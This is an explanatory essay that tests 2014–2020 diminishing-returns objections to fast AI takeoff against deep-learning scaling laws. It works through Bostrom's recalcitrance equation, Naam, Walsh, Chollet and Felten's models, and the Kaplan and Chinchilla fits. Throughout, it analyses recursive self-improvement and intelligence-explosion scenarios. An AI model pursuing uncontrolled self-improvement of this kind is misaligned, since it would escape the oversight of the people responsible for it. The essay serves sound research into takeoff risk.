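# Power-law scaling in deep learning as a test of diminishing-returns objections to fast AI takeoff

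## Power laws, diminishing returns and takeoff speed

An AI "takeoff" is the passage from systems of roughly human ability to systems far beyond it. A fast takeoff would take days to months, and a slow one would take years to decades. The usual reason for expecting a fast takeoff is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better still. Between 2014 and 2020, several critics objected that intelligence gets harder to improve as it increases, so this loop would weaken. They had few measurements to go on, but deep learning, the technique behind present-day language models, has since provided some. When developers use more computation to train a model, its errors fall along a smooth curve called a power law, and each additional unit of computation reduces errors by less than the one before. Over the same years,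 AI systems improved very fast. Judging the critics against this record requires care because "diminishing returns" can mean several different things.

### Good's argument and Bostrom's equation

The argument for an intelligence explosion goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he argued that the machine could design a better one, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind.

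Getting from "it could design a better machine" to "explosion" requires many rounds, and each round has to yield enough to drive the next. Good had already made a guess about this. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) he supposed that engineers who could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard could build one with a baby's at many times the expense. From there to "the baby Newton and better" would take only "a further small percentage increase in cost". That is a claim about returns, and a very optimistic one. Good did consider that machines might hit a ceiling, and that very large brains might have insuperable problems of organisation. He bet against the ceiling. (He also guessed 1978 for the date.)

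Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the argument its best-known form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He proposed that the rate at which a system's intelligence changes equals "optimization power", the effort that goes into improving the system, divided by "recalcitrance", the problem's resistance to that effort. His definition of a fast takeoff is stricter than common usage. According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 6*, a fast takeoff in his sense takes minutes to days, a moderate one takes months or years, and a slow one takes decades or centuries. Bostrom expected optimization power to increase once AI reached human level, first because success would attract money, and then because the system would pass what he called the crossover, the point after which it does most of the work of improving itself.

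Ordinary tools are a long way from crossover, as a calculation in the guide shows. Suppose Google makes web search 10 per cent faster. If its employees spend half a per cent of their working hours searching, the improvement saves them 0.05 per cent of their time. Google's next improvement then arrives about 1.0005 times as fast, so the feedback loop exists but is too small to notice.

Everything then depends on what the resistance does. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, works the equation through. Write I for intelligence, O for effort and R for resistance:

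dI/dt = O / R

If outside researchers supply a constant amount of effort, β, and the system adds effort in proportion to its own intelligence, total effort is O = αI + β. If resistance, R, is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If R rises in proportion to I, then in the long run a system twice as intelligent applies twice the effort against twice the resistance. It gains the same amount per year as before, so growth is linear. If R rises only as the square root of I, growth is roughly quadratic. Knowing that returns diminish therefore settles little about the speed of takeoff without knowing how steeply they diminish.

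Bostrom attached no units to any of the three quantities, as Benthall complains. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply to another critic by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that works on AI risk, defends Bostrom by noting that he meant the equations to be "intended for illustration only" and expected resistance to stop being constant near the physical limits of computing.

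A year before Bostrom's book, Eliezer Yudkowsky used nuclear chain reactions to approach the same problem in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). In a pile of uranium, k is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Yudkowsky recalls that Enrico Fermi's first pile had a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. It was that slow only because the margin above 1 came from a small share of neutrons that arrive late. With the same k from prompt neutrons alone, which are released immediately, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of growth therefore depends on both how much each round returns and how long a round takes.

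Yudkowsky calls the corresponding quantity in AI "returns on cognitive reinvestment", and he describes what the world would look like if these returns were poor, a case he calls the "intelligence fizzle". If performance grows only as the base-10 logarithm of the work put in, a thousand units of work yield 3. Reinvesting those 3 brings the work to 1,003 units, which yield 3.0013, so reinvestment adds almost nothing even in the first round. This is the diminishing-returns objection in its purest form, and it is a claim about the shape of a curve, which can be measured.

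### Training, compute and loss

A deep-learning model is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, many billions of them in a modern language model. Training sets those numbers. A program gives the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of one) that might come next. The program then adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this over an enormous body of text.

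Compute is the number of arithmetic operations needed to train or run a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). According to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-2 took about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, GPT-3 about 3 × 10²³ and GPT-4 about 2 × 10²⁵. Each model therefore took roughly seventy times as much training compute as the one before.

Loss is a model's average prediction error, so lower is better. For language models, the error on each word is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct word. This is about 0.7 if the probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. No model can reach zero loss, because nobody could always guess the next word of an unfamiliar text. The part of the loss that no model could remove is called the irreducible loss, and the rest is the reducible loss.

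A scaling law is a fitted formula for how loss falls as compute, data or model size grows. In its simplest form, the reducible loss is proportional to C^(−κ), where C is compute and κ, the scaling exponent, is a small positive number. The smaller κ is, the more compute each further reduction in loss requires.

### How a straight line can mislead

A power law is a relation in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. It helps to see one next to its neighbours. Take an input that quadruples from row to row, and four outputs that all start at 1:

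| Input x | Linear: x | Logarithmic: 1 + log₂ x | Power law: √x | Exponential: 2^(x−1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| 16 | 16 | 5 | 4 | 32,768 |
| 64 | 64 | 7 | 8 | about 9 × 10¹⁸ |
| 256 | 256 | 9 | 16 | about 6 × 10⁷⁶ |

Each quadrupling of the input adds 2 to the logarithmic output and doubles the power-law output. Both have diminishing returns. Raising the input from 1 to 4 adds 1 unit of power-law output for 3 units of input, while raising it from 64 to 256 adds 8 units for 192, which is an eighth as much per unit of input. The logarithm's returns diminish faster, so its output falls further behind as the input grows.

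On a chart where both axes are logarithmic, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the points from the power-law column are evenly spaced along a rising straight line. The step from 64 to 256 looks no wider than the step from 1 to 4, though it is sixty-four times as large. The line's apparent steepness is also uninformative, because whoever draws the chart can stretch the axes until the line runs from corner to corner. Forethought makes this complaint about the best-known scaling charts, which OpenAI published in 2020. The first appears to show strong, steady progress, though loss only halves, from 6 to 3, while compute grows a millionfold.

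The meaning of a straight line on a chart depends on which axes are logarithmic. If both are, the line shows a power law. If only the horizontal axis is, the line shows a logarithmic relation, as in OpenAI's 2024 chart for its o1 model, where accuracy on competition mathematics rises in a straight line against compute. If only the vertical axis is logarithmic and the horizontal axis is time, the line shows exponential growth. AI reports contain all three kinds of chart, often within a few pages of each other.

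Diminishing returns alone do not imply a ceiling. If each generation of a system gains half as much intelligence as the last one gained, the system will never more than double its intelligence, as Walsh (2016) observes in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*. But gains of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink, and their sum eventually passes any number. *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, a two-line note on Gwern.net, uses the phrase differently, to mean doing worse than the known power law predicts. A model that lands exactly on the curve does not show diminishing returns in this sense, although it does in the ordinary one.

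A scaling law doesn't include time, so working out progress over time also requires the input's growth rate. If each row of the table represents a year, the input quadruples annually. The logarithmic output then rises by 2 a year, while the power-law output doubles every year, growing exponentially despite steeply falling returns. The compute behind leading models was also roughly quadrupling each year, according to estimates from the research institute Epoch AI that Forethought cites.

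Better methods add to this. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a method needs to reach a given performance, and on the same estimates the compute needed was falling by a factor of about three each year. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date, so four times the physical compute and three times the efficiency give twelve times the effective compute in a year. Forethought cautions that such refinements don't change the shape of the curve. If a given gain in quality took a huge multiple of compute before, it still does, although the starting amount is smaller.

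*The Race to Efficiency* (2025) concludes that any lasting exponential trend depends on improving some measure of efficiency, meaning results relative to the time and energy used. A fast takeoff is more demanding because it would require manyfold growth within days to months. Nobody builds data centres that fast, so most of the growth would have to come from better methods.

### Three curves

There are at least three curves in this story, and each of them can show diminishing returns.

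Scaling laws describe how performance changes with compute. Developers keep the training recipe roughly fixed, increase the compute and measure how far the loss falls.

Another curve relates performance to useful results. Lower loss matters only if it helps produce things people want, such as working programs, correct diagnoses and new research. Once a transcription tool makes one error in a thousand words, halving its errors saves the typist very little work. But when a job needs twenty steps in a row to go right, a system that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time finishes about 12 per cent of such jobs, while one that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time finishes about 82 per cent. Forethought raises the possibility that financial returns might likewise grow very quickly with technical quality, even though quality grows slowly with resources.

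The curve from research effort to better methods is the closest of the three to Bostrom's resistance. The objection here is that ideas get harder to find. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the amount of AI labour is compute multiplied by efficiency, so doubling efficiency doubles the research workforce. If each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much work as the last, the doubled workforce finishes it in the same time and progress is exponential. If each takes 1.6 times as much work, it takes only 0.8 times as long as the last, and progress accelerates. If each takes four times as much work, it takes twice as long as the last, and progress slows. Ideas get harder to find in all three cases, but at different rates. The research returns, r, measure this as the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles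 when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, full automation would make progress accelerate.

The curves form a loop. Research effort yields better methods, better methods raise effective compute, effective compute raises performance, and performance, if it is useful for research, adds to the effort. A shallow stretch in one curve slows the whole loop, but a steep stretch in another can make up for it. The calculation with the fixed stock of chips leaves out part of the loop because it counts only more AI labour, not any gain in how clever each worker is. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* therefore calls it a "labour explosion". Progress can also be dangerous or disruptive without accelerating. If automation made research run at a constant ten times its previous speed, each year would bring a decade of progress.

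In 2013, Yudkowsky asked each side in this dispute to write down its assumed curve of returns, so that history could prove some of the curves wrong. His request relies on the rule that a result supports an objection only if the result was more likely under that objection than under the rival view. If believers in a fast takeoff also expected added compute to bring diminishing reductions in loss, then observing this pattern supports neither side, however steeply the returns appear to fall on linear axes.

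## What the diminishing-returns critics claimed, 2014–2020

Several critics of fast takeoff specified a curve for diminishing returns, or gave enough detail for a reader to draw one. Their arguments lead to different expectations, though people often group them under "intelligence has diminishing returns". Some imply that progress will stall, others that it will continue at a steady pace while its inputs grow exponentially, and others only that self-improvement won't lead to runaway progress.

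### Better minds on a fixed budget

In early 2014 the science-fiction writer Ramez Naam drew an analogy with computational chemistry in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing than it did when the field began in the 1950s, but simulating molecules is still hard. An exact answer requires solving the Schrödinger equation, which nobody attempts for more than a few electrons. Even the fastest and least accurate approximations scale as N², so doubling the size of the problem quadruples the work. Naam supposed that designing a mind might also be an N² problem.

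His figures follow from a short calculation. Suppose a human team with an intelligence of 1 builds an AI with an intelligence of 2, and a mind twice as intelligent takes four times the effort to design. The AI can put in twice the team's effort, which yields √2 times the intelligence, so the next AI is about 40 per cent more intelligent than its designer. That AI puts in 1.4 times its designer's effort, so its successor is only 19 per cent more intelligent. The levels run 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and so on towards 4, so the first AI's descendants never exceed double its intelligence.

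Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes an earlier version of Naam's essay, in which the AI's successor was only 70 per cent as intelligent as the AI itself. Naam had apparently divided by √2 where he should have multiplied. Gwern points out that an AI could always do better than 70 per cent by copying itself.

In a follow-up essay, Naam published a reader's chart of other difficulty curves. Intelligence grew without limit if difficulty rose in step with it, but levelled off if difficulty rose as the square, the cube or an exponential of intelligence. Naam concluded that almost any departure from linear difficulty rules out a runaway. The level at which growth stops, however, varies widely. When difficulty rises as the power p of intelligence, the same calculation gives a ceiling of 2^(p/(p−1)) times the human team, which is 2.8 for the cube, 4 for the square, 8 for a power of 1.5 and 2,048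 for a power of 1.1. In *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, a friendly rebuttal, Hertling (2014) compared the question to Drake's equation for the number of alien civilisations, a chain of factors whose values nobody knows precisely. Naam's model has only one such unknown, how steeply difficulty rises, but its result depends just as much on a value nobody knows precisely.

The ceiling also depends on how the designers work. Each AI in the calculation gets one fixed stretch of time on fixed hardware, and it starts its design from nothing. If designers can build on what their predecessors did, the ceiling vanishes. Say that reaching intelligence I takes I² units of work in all, and that a system does I units of work per year. Then

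d(I²)/dt = I, so dI/dt = 1/2

and intelligence rises by the same amount every year, without limit. The difficulty is exactly as steep as before. Gwern raises a related objection, that Naam holds the computing budget fixed. One could equally say that each doubling of intelligence costs more computation than the last, and then a designer who keeps getting more computers keeps going.

Naam's premise, applied to deep learning, predicts a power law in which ability grows as the square root of resources. His conclusion holds only if resources stay constant. He had a reason to expect little investment, since he thought companies had hardly any incentive to build strong AI.

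### Shrinking gains with and without a ceiling

Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, derived a ceiling more simply. His gains halve each time, so they form a geometric series. A first gain of g leads to a total of g + g/2 + g/4 + …, which never exceeds 2g. A system that starts at 1 and first gains 1/2 never gets past 2, but one that first gains 5 approaches 11. Walsh's limit of a doubling therefore depends on the size of the first step as well as on the halving. Naam's successive AIs improve by factors of 2^(1/2), 2^(1/4), 2^(1/8) and so on, and the exponents form the same kind of series, which adds up to 1.

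A series of shrinking gains can converge, meaning its sum approaches a finite limit, or diverge, meaning its sum doesn't. The table gives the total gain for three systems, each with a first gain of 1/2.

| Successive gains | Total after 10 rounds | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … | 2.02 | 4.20 | 6.49 |
| 1/2, 1/(2√2), 1/(2√3), … | 2.51 | 9.29 | 30.90 |

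The middle row grows without limit because its fractions can be split into groups that each add more than 1/2. The first group is 1/3 and 1/4, the next is the four fractions from 1/5 to 1/8, and the next is the eight after those. Each group is twice as long as the one before, so the growth gets very slow.

The rows are hard to tell apart from the first few rounds alone, because the gains shrink in all of them. The ratio between successive gains is more informative. It stays at a half in Walsh's series and rises towards one in the other two. But a ratio that rises towards one doesn't prove that the total grows without limit, because gains of 1/n² also have such a ratio and their sum converges.

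So a critic who predicts a stall needs evidence for a convergent series. Walsh's evidence was that learning algorithms frequently "top out" on a task, after which no amount of tweaking seems to help. If this is true of deep learning, adding data, parameters and tuning to one method should stop reducing the loss while it is still well above the irreducible loss. Flattening at the irreducible loss would not be evidence either way. But Walsh's own account of recent progress fits this prediction poorly. He attributed deep learning's successes largely to larger data sets and deeper networks, and quoted the AI researcher Yann LeCun's explanation that earlier speech-recognition networks "were not big enough".

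He also borrowed an argument from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and Mark Greaves, who in 2011 described a "complexity brake". They argued that the deeper researchers go into a natural system such as the mind, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. Because this difficulty comes from the subject itself, AI systems could improve exponentially and still make slower progress on raising intelligence, if that problem got harder faster than they improved. A smooth curve of falling loss wouldn't refute this, because the argument is about how much progress a given amount of research effort produces.

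Walsh predicted superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, and thought people might have to program much of it "painfully" themselves.

### A finite pool of discoveries

The most explicit model came from François Chollet, who later created the deep-learning library Keras. Chollet (2012), in *The Singularity is not coming*, began with the puzzle that science had not seemed to speed up as its resources grew. The number of scientists had doubled about every 50 years between 1500 and 1900, and then grew about tenfold every 50 years. Computers had become a million times faster since 1960, and each discovery supplied tools for the next. Yet in his judgement, physics advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than between 1890 and 1940. This was an impression, because he had no measurement of progress to compare with the measured growth in resources.

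To explain it, he simulated a scientific field as a pool of 100 possible discoveries. Each had a random impact and required a random amount of effort, both between 0 and 100. Researchers arrived one after another with 100 points of effort each, and picked the remaining discoveries that gave the most impact for that effort. Averaged over 100 trials, the first researcher's discoveries had a total impact of 801, the second's 310 and the third's 246.

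Chollet called this an exponential decline, which would mean that each researcher contributes a fixed fraction of what the last one did. But in his numbers, the second contribution is 39 per cent of the first, and the third is 79 per cent of the second. A square-root law fits much better. If total impact grew as the square root of total effort, the three contributions would be 801, 332 and 255. This pattern is expected when possible contributions vary evenly and at random in both the effort they take and the impact they have, and researchers start with those that offer the most impact per unit of effort. Total impact then grows roughly as the square root of effort until about two-thirds of the available impact has been used up.

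The mismatch matters because a square-root law is a power law. While high-return opportunities remain, a field whose resources double every decade would increase its total impact by 41 per cent every decade. Its impact would grow exponentially rather than linearly, though more slowly than its resources.

For a self-improving AI, Chollet dropped the simulation and assumed that each discovery is worth a fixed fraction of the one before. At a given level of effort, the nth discovery is worth K/fⁿ, where f is greater than 1. With f equal to 2, the tenth is worth about a thousandth of K. The total value of the discoveries never exceeds K/(f−1), and because what the AI has learned determines how fast it works, its speed levels off too. The rate of progress falls towards zero, "like that of a frustrated grad student", because each discovery is smaller than the last and the AI can't speed up enough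 to compensate.

Chollet then let resources grow. If the AI's resources multiply by f at every step, the increase cancels the fall in impact, and each step adds the same amount. This is his argument that exponential inputs produce linear progress. It only works if extra resources make each discovery bigger. If they only brought the same discoveries sooner, the total would still stay below K/(f−1). Resources must also multiply by almost exactly f. If they multiply by a little less, the steps shrink and progress stalls, and if they multiply by a little more, the steps grow exponentially. Chollet thought that resource growth nearly cancels the fall in impact because progress in science had looked linear to him.

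He acknowledged conditions that would change the result. If the pool were unlimited, he wrote, progress would be proportional to effort. New paradigms can also enlarge the pool, although he modelled paradigms as a finite pool of their own. And if enough big discoveries remained, an AI's progress could be exponential at first. This last concession is important to the dispute about takeoff, because an entire takeoff could happen during that early period.

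### Exponential effort, steady progress

Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, used a measured curve in the argument he published in January 2018 on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* argues that there is no theoretical basis for the idea that growth might become literally infinite. His next post was about computer chess.

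The Elo ratings of chess programs rose nearly linearly for more than 30 years, while computing capacity and the performance of the algorithms grew exponentially. Exponential inputs produced linear gains in skill, at least as measured by Elo. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should win 64 per cent of the time, whatever their ratings, so linear growth in Elo also means that each year's program beats the previous year's by the same margin. If deep learning resembles chess, multiplying compute by a given factor should add about the same number of points each time, on whatever scale best measures ability, and steady progress should last only while compute keeps growing exponentially.

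Economists found a similar pattern in chipmaking. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, estimated the number of researchers behind this growth by dividing spending on research and development by the wages of skilled workers. It found that keeping up the same pace took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971, so each researcher achieved far less.

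This is the best evidence available to the critics, because it measures both the effort and the result. But it damages the case for a fast takeoff less than an 18-fold increase might seem to. Those 43 years contained about 21 doublings, so each doubling took only about 15 per cent more research than the one before. In a closed loop, where every doubling of chip density also doubled the research workforce, the next doubling would have arrived in a little over half the time. In reality, denser chips didn't create more engineers, so companies had to hire them. The diminishing returns that Bloom and colleagues measured made human research expensive, but they were too weak to stop a loop in which the product does the research.

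The conclusion depends heavily on the field. The same economists found that research productivity across the US economy halved about every 13 years, while the economy's efficiency grew far more slowly than chip density, so a closed loop with that record would slow down.

### Loops that speed up without exploding

Felten used chess to draw a conclusion about feedback. Suppose that designing machines is like playing chess, so that exponential increases in the designer's intelligence bring only linear increases in its skill as a designer. Then intelligence I grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm:

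dI/dt = log I

After a long time T, intelligence is roughly T log T, which he described as barely more than linear. A system with an intelligence of a million improves only twice as fast as one with an intelligence of a thousand, because the logarithm of a million is twice that of a thousand. Starting from 2 and using natural logarithms, the system takes about 177 units of time to reach a thousand and about 78,600 to reach a million. If the rate of growth equalled intelligence itself rather than its logarithm, it would take 6.2 and 13.1 units.

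Felten's system never stops improving, and its improvement keeps speeding up slightly. That makes it a counterexample to Yudkowsky's remark, disputed in *Why AI may not foom*, that a chain of improvements that feeds back into itself should either peter out rapidly or explode. The result depends heavily on where the logarithm enters the model. In the fizzle that Yudkowsky described in 2013, the level of performance is the logarithm of all the work done so far, and progress slows almost to nothing. Felten made the speed of improvement the logarithm of the level. Evidence from chess can't establish which rule suits machine design, because these programs played chess and people designed them. Felten said that nobody could know for sure. He found it "very plausible" that machine design has chess-like returns, and claimed only that the burden of proof lies with those who expect an explosion.

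Naam and Chollet offered existing feedback loops as evidence. Naam's favourite example was Intel, which used tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then ran better design software. The doubling time still stayed roughly constant. Intel's record is a reasonable argument against assuming that feedback loops lead to explosive growth. But it doesn't resemble Naam's own ceiling, because a constant doubling time is exponential growth. Intel's research effort also grew, whereas Naam's calculation assumed a fixed budget.

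In *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), Chollet generalised the point, arguing that science, military empires and personal investments all build on their own results. When one part of such a system improves, he wrote, other parts become bottlenecks, and smarter components are harder to coordinate. He concluded that self-improving systems tend to progress linearly or along S-shaped curves, and that AI would keep improving at the pace of civilisation as a whole. For deep learning, this implies that AI tools will speed up some parts of research while experiments, hardware or people hold back the rest. Thorstad (2022) raised further doubts about feedback in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, making a philosophical case that the hypothesis depends on implausible assumptions about growth.

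### Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet

Yudkowsky answered Chollet's 2017 essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had claimed that no complex real-world system grows by a constant factor in each period. Yudkowsky replied that world GDP is an obvious counterexample, and he was right about that specific claim. The world economy has many bottlenecks, but people keep finding ways around them and output keeps compounding.

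It's a weaker reply to the larger argument. Felten calculated that GDP growth of 3 per cent a year means a doubling about every 23 years, so exponential growth can be very far from a takeoff. The economy also grew by adding people, machines and researchers, which is consistent with Bloom and colleagues' picture of rising effort. The longer record is more favourable to Yudkowsky. In a comment under Felten's first post, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, noted that GDP has grown roughly exponentially only since about 1950. Before that, growth accelerated, with population growing at 0.001 per cent a year, later at 0.01, then at 0.1 and then at 1. So a feedback loop through human invention did speed up, but it did so over millennia, which is little evidence about what could happen within months.

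Yudkowsky broadly agreed with Chollet that recent scientific progress looks linear, but blamed "human bureaucracies shooting themselves in the foot". An AI wouldn't share that handicap, but he offered no evidence that the cause is bureaucracy rather than a shortage of easy discoveries. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who agreed with parts of Chollet's essay, thought instead that scientific progress has been accelerating. They had no agreed unit of progress, so each could interpret the same history as fitting the curve he expected.

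Yudkowsky's other main example was AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without using records of human games. After three days it was far better than any human. Chollet had inferred that machines would be limited because clever people don't take over the world, and because even they rely on knowledge that accumulates slowly. AlphaGo Zero shows that neither inference holds in general, since it surpassed centuries of accumulated Go knowledge on its own within days.

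But the program is almost no evidence about returns to self-improvement, because people designed its learning algorithm and the program did not redesign it. Yudkowsky acknowledged that he saw nothing like a self-improving "seed AI" in the episode. A program can also play unlimited practice games of Go and score each one exactly, which isn't possible for most research problems. Every curve in this dispute, including Walsh's, is consistent with a system crossing the human range quickly in a domain like that.

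In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky guessed that if the brains of AI researchers ran a thousand times as fast but their computers didn't, progress might be only 50 times as fast. He also guessed that processors a thousand times as fast would speed up present research by a factor of 5 at most. Both guesses involve severely diminishing returns. But progress at 50 times the normal speed would still deliver a year's advances every week, so he could accept Chollet's bottlenecks and keep most of his own conclusion. He called it the "harmless supernova fallacy" to infer that something is harmless because it is bounded, since a supernova's heat is finite but still deadly. Bounds and bottlenecks are reassuring only if someone can say roughly where they lie, and Chollet hadn't done so.

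### What each claim leads one to expect

The table compares the claims with observations of deep learning. A training run is enough to check some of them, such as whether loss flattens as compute grows. The claims about feedback are harder to check, because testing them requires AI systems that do a large share of AI research.

| Expectation | Source and claim | Observation it predicts | Observation that would count against it |
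|---|---|---|---|
| Progress will stall | Naam: difficulty outruns ability on a fixed budget | On fixed hardware, each AI-designed generation brings a smaller percentage gain, heading for a limit | Percentage gains hold steady or grow on fixed hardware |
| Progress will stall | Walsh: learning algorithms top out | Loss stops falling well above the irreducible loss, despite more data, parameters and tuning | Loss keeps falling along a power law as compute grows |
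| Progress will stall | Chollet: each discovery is worth a fixed fraction of the last | Equal research effort brings gains that shrink by a constant ratio | The ratio between successive gains climbs towards one |
| Progress will be linear given exponential inputs | Chollet: growing resources cancel growing difficulty | Ability rises steadily while money, staff and compute multiply | Ability grows exponentially on an agreed scale |
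| Progress will be linear given exponential inputs | Felten: skill follows the logarithm of computing | Each multiplication of compute adds the same number of points | Equal multiplications of compute add more and more points |
| Progress will be linear on a logarithmic chart given growing effort | Bloom and colleagues: ideas get harder to find | A constant doubling time requires ever more research effort | The doubling time holds steady while research effort stays flat |
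| Feedback will not explode | Felten: intelligence grows as T log T | Research speeds up only slightly as AI designers become far more able | Research speeds up in proportion to the designers' ability |
| Feedback will not explode | Chollet in 2017: bottlenecks hold back self-improvement | AI speeds up parts of research while hardware, experiments or people limit the whole | The whole research process speeds up about as much as its automated parts |

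## What scaling laws measure and how steeply returns fall

The first broad measurements of deep learning's returns appeared in December 2017, a month before Felten's posts. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Baidu, 2017) measured how errors fall as training data grow in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. The experiments used about 50 years of GPU time (GPUs are the chips that train most neural networks). For each task, the researchers trained models on subsets of the training set, each about twice the size of the last, with the largest hundreds of times the size of the smallest. They searched for the best model size for each subset and scored the models on examples kept out of training.

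Errors fell along a power law in all four tasks, but much more steeply in some than in others. The last column below follows from the exponents. If the error varies as data to the power −κ, halving the error takes 2^(1/κ) times as much data.

| Task | Scaling exponent for data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 0.309 | about 9 times |
| Speech recognition | 0.299 | about 10 times |
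| Translation | 0.128 | about 225 times |
| Predicting text by the character | 0.094 | about 1,600 times |
| Predicting text by the word | 0.066 | about 39,000 times |

Most earlier theory predicted an exponent of 0.5 or 1, which means that halving the error would take two to four times as much data. Real tasks needed more data than that, and language needed the most.

Better designs didn't make the lines steeper. In word prediction, error fell with almost exactly the same exponent for two quite different kinds of network. A better training algorithm for the character models cut their errors by about 5 per cent but barely changed the slope. Hestness and colleagues found nothing that changed an exponent, though they noted that the potential gains from doing so for language would be immense.

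Each model of fixed size leveled off as its training data grew. A speech model with 1.7 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) stopped improving at around 170 hours of recordings, and one with 6 million stopped at around 860 hours. Larger models followed the power law up to larger amounts of data. Someone who tried only the smallest model would have seen a learning algorithm "top out", as Walsh put it, even though a larger network improved further.

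### A million times the compute

Two years later, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) measured the returns to compute as well as data. The researchers, from OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University, trained transformers, the type of network behind present-day language models, on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and their data sets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. A network's shape had little effect on the loss, even when its ratio of width to depth varied by a factor of 40.

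Scale mattered a lot more. The loss fell as a power law in model size (exponent 0.076) and in data (exponent 0.095). The exponent for compute was 0.050 when compute was split optimally between model size and data, and this relation held while compute grew by a factor of about a hundred million.

If loss varies as C^(−0.050), then multiplying compute by x multiplies the loss by x^(−0.050). Halving the loss therefore requires

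x = 2^(1/0.050) = 2²⁰ = 1,048,576

or about a million times the compute. Each doubling removes about 3.4 per cent of the loss, and it takes twenty doublings to remove half.

When the exponent is this small, slight changes in it greatly change the answer. Kaplan and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.057 when they processed the same amount of text at every training step, which would lower the answer to about 190,000. They recommended the 0.050 trend for predictions because it corrects for the compute wasted when that amount is badly chosen.

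They acknowledged that "there are diminishing returns with increasing scale". They also knew that their formula couldn't hold forever, because it lets the loss fall to zero. Their laws for compute and data contradicted each other at around 9 × 10²³ FLOP, about three times the compute used to train GPT-3, where the loss would be about 1.7. They warned that this point could be off by a factor of ten either way. They saw no sign of the curve levelling off in their experiments.

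### Ninety times the compute

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) revised both the training recipe and the formula. They trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. For a tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan and colleagues had advised making the model 5.5 times larger and using only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann's team found that model size and data should grow by the same factor, about 3.2.

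Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to how training ends. Training usually makes large adjustments to a model at first and small ones towards the end. Kaplan and colleagues took some of their losses from the middle of long runs, before the small adjustments, so those losses were higher than a run planned to end at that point would have reached. To test their recommended balance of model size and data, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It did better on a wide range of tasks than DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but was trained on less than a quarter of the data with the same compute budget.

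Their formula for the loss has three parts:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the irreducible loss. The A term is the loss from the model being too small, and the B term is the loss from training on too little text. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so compute is roughly 6ND.

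To halve the reducible loss, which is everything except E, a developer has to halve both the A and B terms, because they stay in a fixed proportion at the best split of compute. Halving the A term takes 2^(1/0.34), or 7.7, times the parameters. Halving the B term takes 2^(1/0.28), or 11.9, times the tokens. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so it has to grow by a factor of 7.7 × 11.9, or about 91. In general, the reducible loss is proportional to compute to the power −αβ/(α+β), which here is about −0.154.

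Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI found that some of these constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), they recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart and refitted the same formula. The original constants implied that a model of Chinchilla's size should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, but DeepMind had used 20, which its other two methods supported. The original margins of error were also so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. DeepMind's researchers confirmed that the errors occurred because their fitting program had stopped too early.

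The refit has E = 1.82, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. Halving the reducible loss now takes 7.3 times the parameters and 6.7 times the tokens, or about 49 times the compute. The compute multiple would be about 61 if both exponents were one standard error lower, and about 40 if both were one standard error higher. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to DeepMind's runs on a different collection of text, using a single exponent of 0.353 for both terms, which gives a multiple of 51.

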